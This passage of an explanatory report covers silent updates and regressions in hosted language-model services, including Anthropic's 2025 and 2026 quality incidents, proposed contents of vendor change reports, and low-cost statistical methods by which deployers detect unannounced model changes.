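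The third fault had been present for months, hidden by a workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem. The fault then came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

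Anthropic took about a month to correct the misrouting. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. Anthropic described two of the faults in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the first began. It credited users' reports with helping to find them.

Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the systems that served customers. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous testing of its live systems and better debugging tools.

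The retailer would probably have missed the early misrouting too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about eight of its 1,000 test conversations would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those had failed, its score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, well within ordinary variation. At 16%, its score would have fallen by eight points under the same assumption, which a test that day could have detected.

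A similar failure followed in spring 2026, this time in the harness of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed this on 10 April.
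- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It removed this four days later.

Anthropic had tested the prompt instruction for several weeks and found no regressions. One evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. An honest change report on 16 April would have listed no known regressions, so r depends on both the vendor's honesty and the quality of its tests. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

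### What a useful report would contain

Chishti and colleagues observe that release notes describe general improvements but rarely disclose regressions, and are rarely machine-readable. A more useful report would have at least the five parts below, shown here with invented entries.

| Part | Example | How the retailer would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Version 7.1 replaces 7.0 on 3 March at 09:00 UTC | Match each test result or complaint to one version |
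| Parts changed | New model weights and safety filter; same system prompt | Decide which of its own tests the change could affect |
| Old and new results on the same cases | Of 2,000 privacy cases, 12 newly pass and 9 newly fail | Look for regressions that the average hides |
| Known regressions | More often adds text around structured data | Test that behaviour first |
| Tests not run | No tests in Polish or of conversations over 20 messages | Avoid mistaking "untested" for "unchanged" |

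The report should also give the number of cases and repeats behind each result, because finding no difference in 100 cases shows very little about rare failures.

Deployers would also benefit if vendors reported safety results both with and without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most developers reported only one or the other. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 5% of risky requests and the vendor's filter blocks 90% of those answers, so users receive harmful answers to 0.5% of risky requests. The new model gives harmful answers to 10%, but a better filter blocks 95% of them, so the figure for users is still 0.5%. Results with the filter would show no change, but a deployer that uses the model without it would get twice as many harmful answers.

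The vendor can produce the comparison with little computing because it already has both versions and the safety prompts are short. Staff time would cost more than the computing. But even if a report cost $100,000, it would save 200 deployers $940,000 in total if each had the same net gain as the retailer, $4,700. The vendor receives none of that saving directly, though it could benefit if better reports persuade customers to upgrade sooner or pay more.

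### Why vendors hold information back

Details of a vendor's servers and training methods can help its competitors. Anthropic wrote that it does not typically share as much technical detail about its infrastructure as it did in its 2025 account (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected changes in hosted models and asked four companies about them. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

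Keeping test results secret is harder to justify than keeping training methods secret, since any customer can measure a model's behaviour. A vendor could report that a new version refuses fewer requests about fraud without revealing how it trained the model.

But that information could help criminals by showing them which requests to try. The vendor could publish the broad category and give the details only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, or it could delay disclosure until it has fixed the problem. Determined attackers will test a new model anyway, so withholding the information from every deployer may protect users less than it seems to.

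Vendors may also fear that a customer will use a list of known regressions against them in court. But the list can also protect them, because a vendor can argue that the deployer knew of the problem and released the model anyway. The commercial disadvantage may matter more, since a vendor that lists its regressions can look worse than a competitor that has just as many but doesn't disclose them.

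A contract could make disclosure part of the service. The retailer would benefit most from these terms:

- The vendor gives notice before it changes the weights, system prompt or safety filter behind a pinned name.
- It keeps the old and new versions available together for at least 90 days.
- It returns an error after withdrawal and does not redirect requests unless the customer has agreed.
- When it discovers a fault, it promptly gives the dates and the share of requests affected, and identifies the customer's own affected requests where it can.

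The last term would let the retailer find customers who received wrong answers. A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms, but a large bank or cloud platform might get them and pass them on to smaller customers.

Regulators could require a standard change report for every generally available version of a widely used model. California's SB 53 already requires transparency reports, but its risk assessments cover catastrophes, not ordinary regressions. A badly designed rule could encourage vendors to warn that every behaviour may have changed. Deployers would then have to test every area, as they do without a report.

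### How deployers can detect silent updates

A deployer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. *You've Changed* (2025) takes this approach, using a standard statistical test to compare large samples of a model's text from different dates. Large samples make frequent checks expensive. DailyBench, which ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

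Newer methods need only the first word or part of a word. Before a model chooses it, the model calculates a probability for every option, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" repeatedly and average these values for each option. They then calculate

S = average of |mean before − mean after| across the options

A permutation test can check whether S, the difference between the two periods' samples, is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the samples between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. If the original S exceeds almost all the shuffled values, the model or its servers have probably changed.

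*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method for detecting model changes when the vendor does not return probabilities. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. With the temperature at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on a border input it varies between the two. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. B3IT finds such prompts by trying random short inputs three times each, then records 50 answers to each one it keeps. Each later check collects three answers to each of five prompts.

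Both papers measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Paper | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 2025 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Tracking log probabilities | 2025 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
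| B3IT | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The two papers tested different models and changes, so the small gap between the last two methods is weak evidence that either is better. In the 2026 tests, the best older method that used only the text of answers cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Frequent checks can also produce many false alarms. Suppose the retailer uses five border inputs with exact ties and raises an alarm if every input gives the same word three times in a row. An unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of doing this on each input and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of doing it on all five. Daily checks would give one false alarm about every three years, but hourly checks would give eight or nine a year. The retailer can avoid most of these by waiting to see whether the difference lasts, as the B3IT study did by requiring several days of consistent results.

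### What monitoring has found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model offered by a particular company, for varying periods over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models whose weights are public, which many companies host. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that suggests a rate below about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, although endpoints run by one company are not fully independent.

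In the 2026 study, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The study covered only inexpensive endpoints, so the rate of change it found may not apply to the leading vendors' main models. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

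These are suspected changes, and many may have been harmless. But the retailer could use alarms to decide when to run a more expensive test. At 0.86 alarms a year and $1,000 per investigation, the retailer would spend $860 a year, compared with about $10,000 for checks every five weeks. It would still need some scheduled tests to catch changes outside the model.

The cheapest methods do not work on every endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many vendors. B3IT found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints, but it requires control over the temperature setting. Anthropic's newest interface rejects that setting, and Google has deprecated it. A retailer using Sonnet 5.5 may therefore have to compare longer answers. The 500-question check described earlier would cost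 $3.40 each time, or about $177 a year if run weekly.

These methods also would not reliably catch a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a check with 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. A vendor could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model, though this would damage its reputation if customers found out.

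*You've Changed* proposes that developers share the work through community-run observatories. Hourly log-probability checks on 189 endpoints would cost about $26 a year in model use, or 14 cents per endpoint. Someone would still have to maintain the software and investigate the alarms, but one group could do that for every deployer that uses those models.
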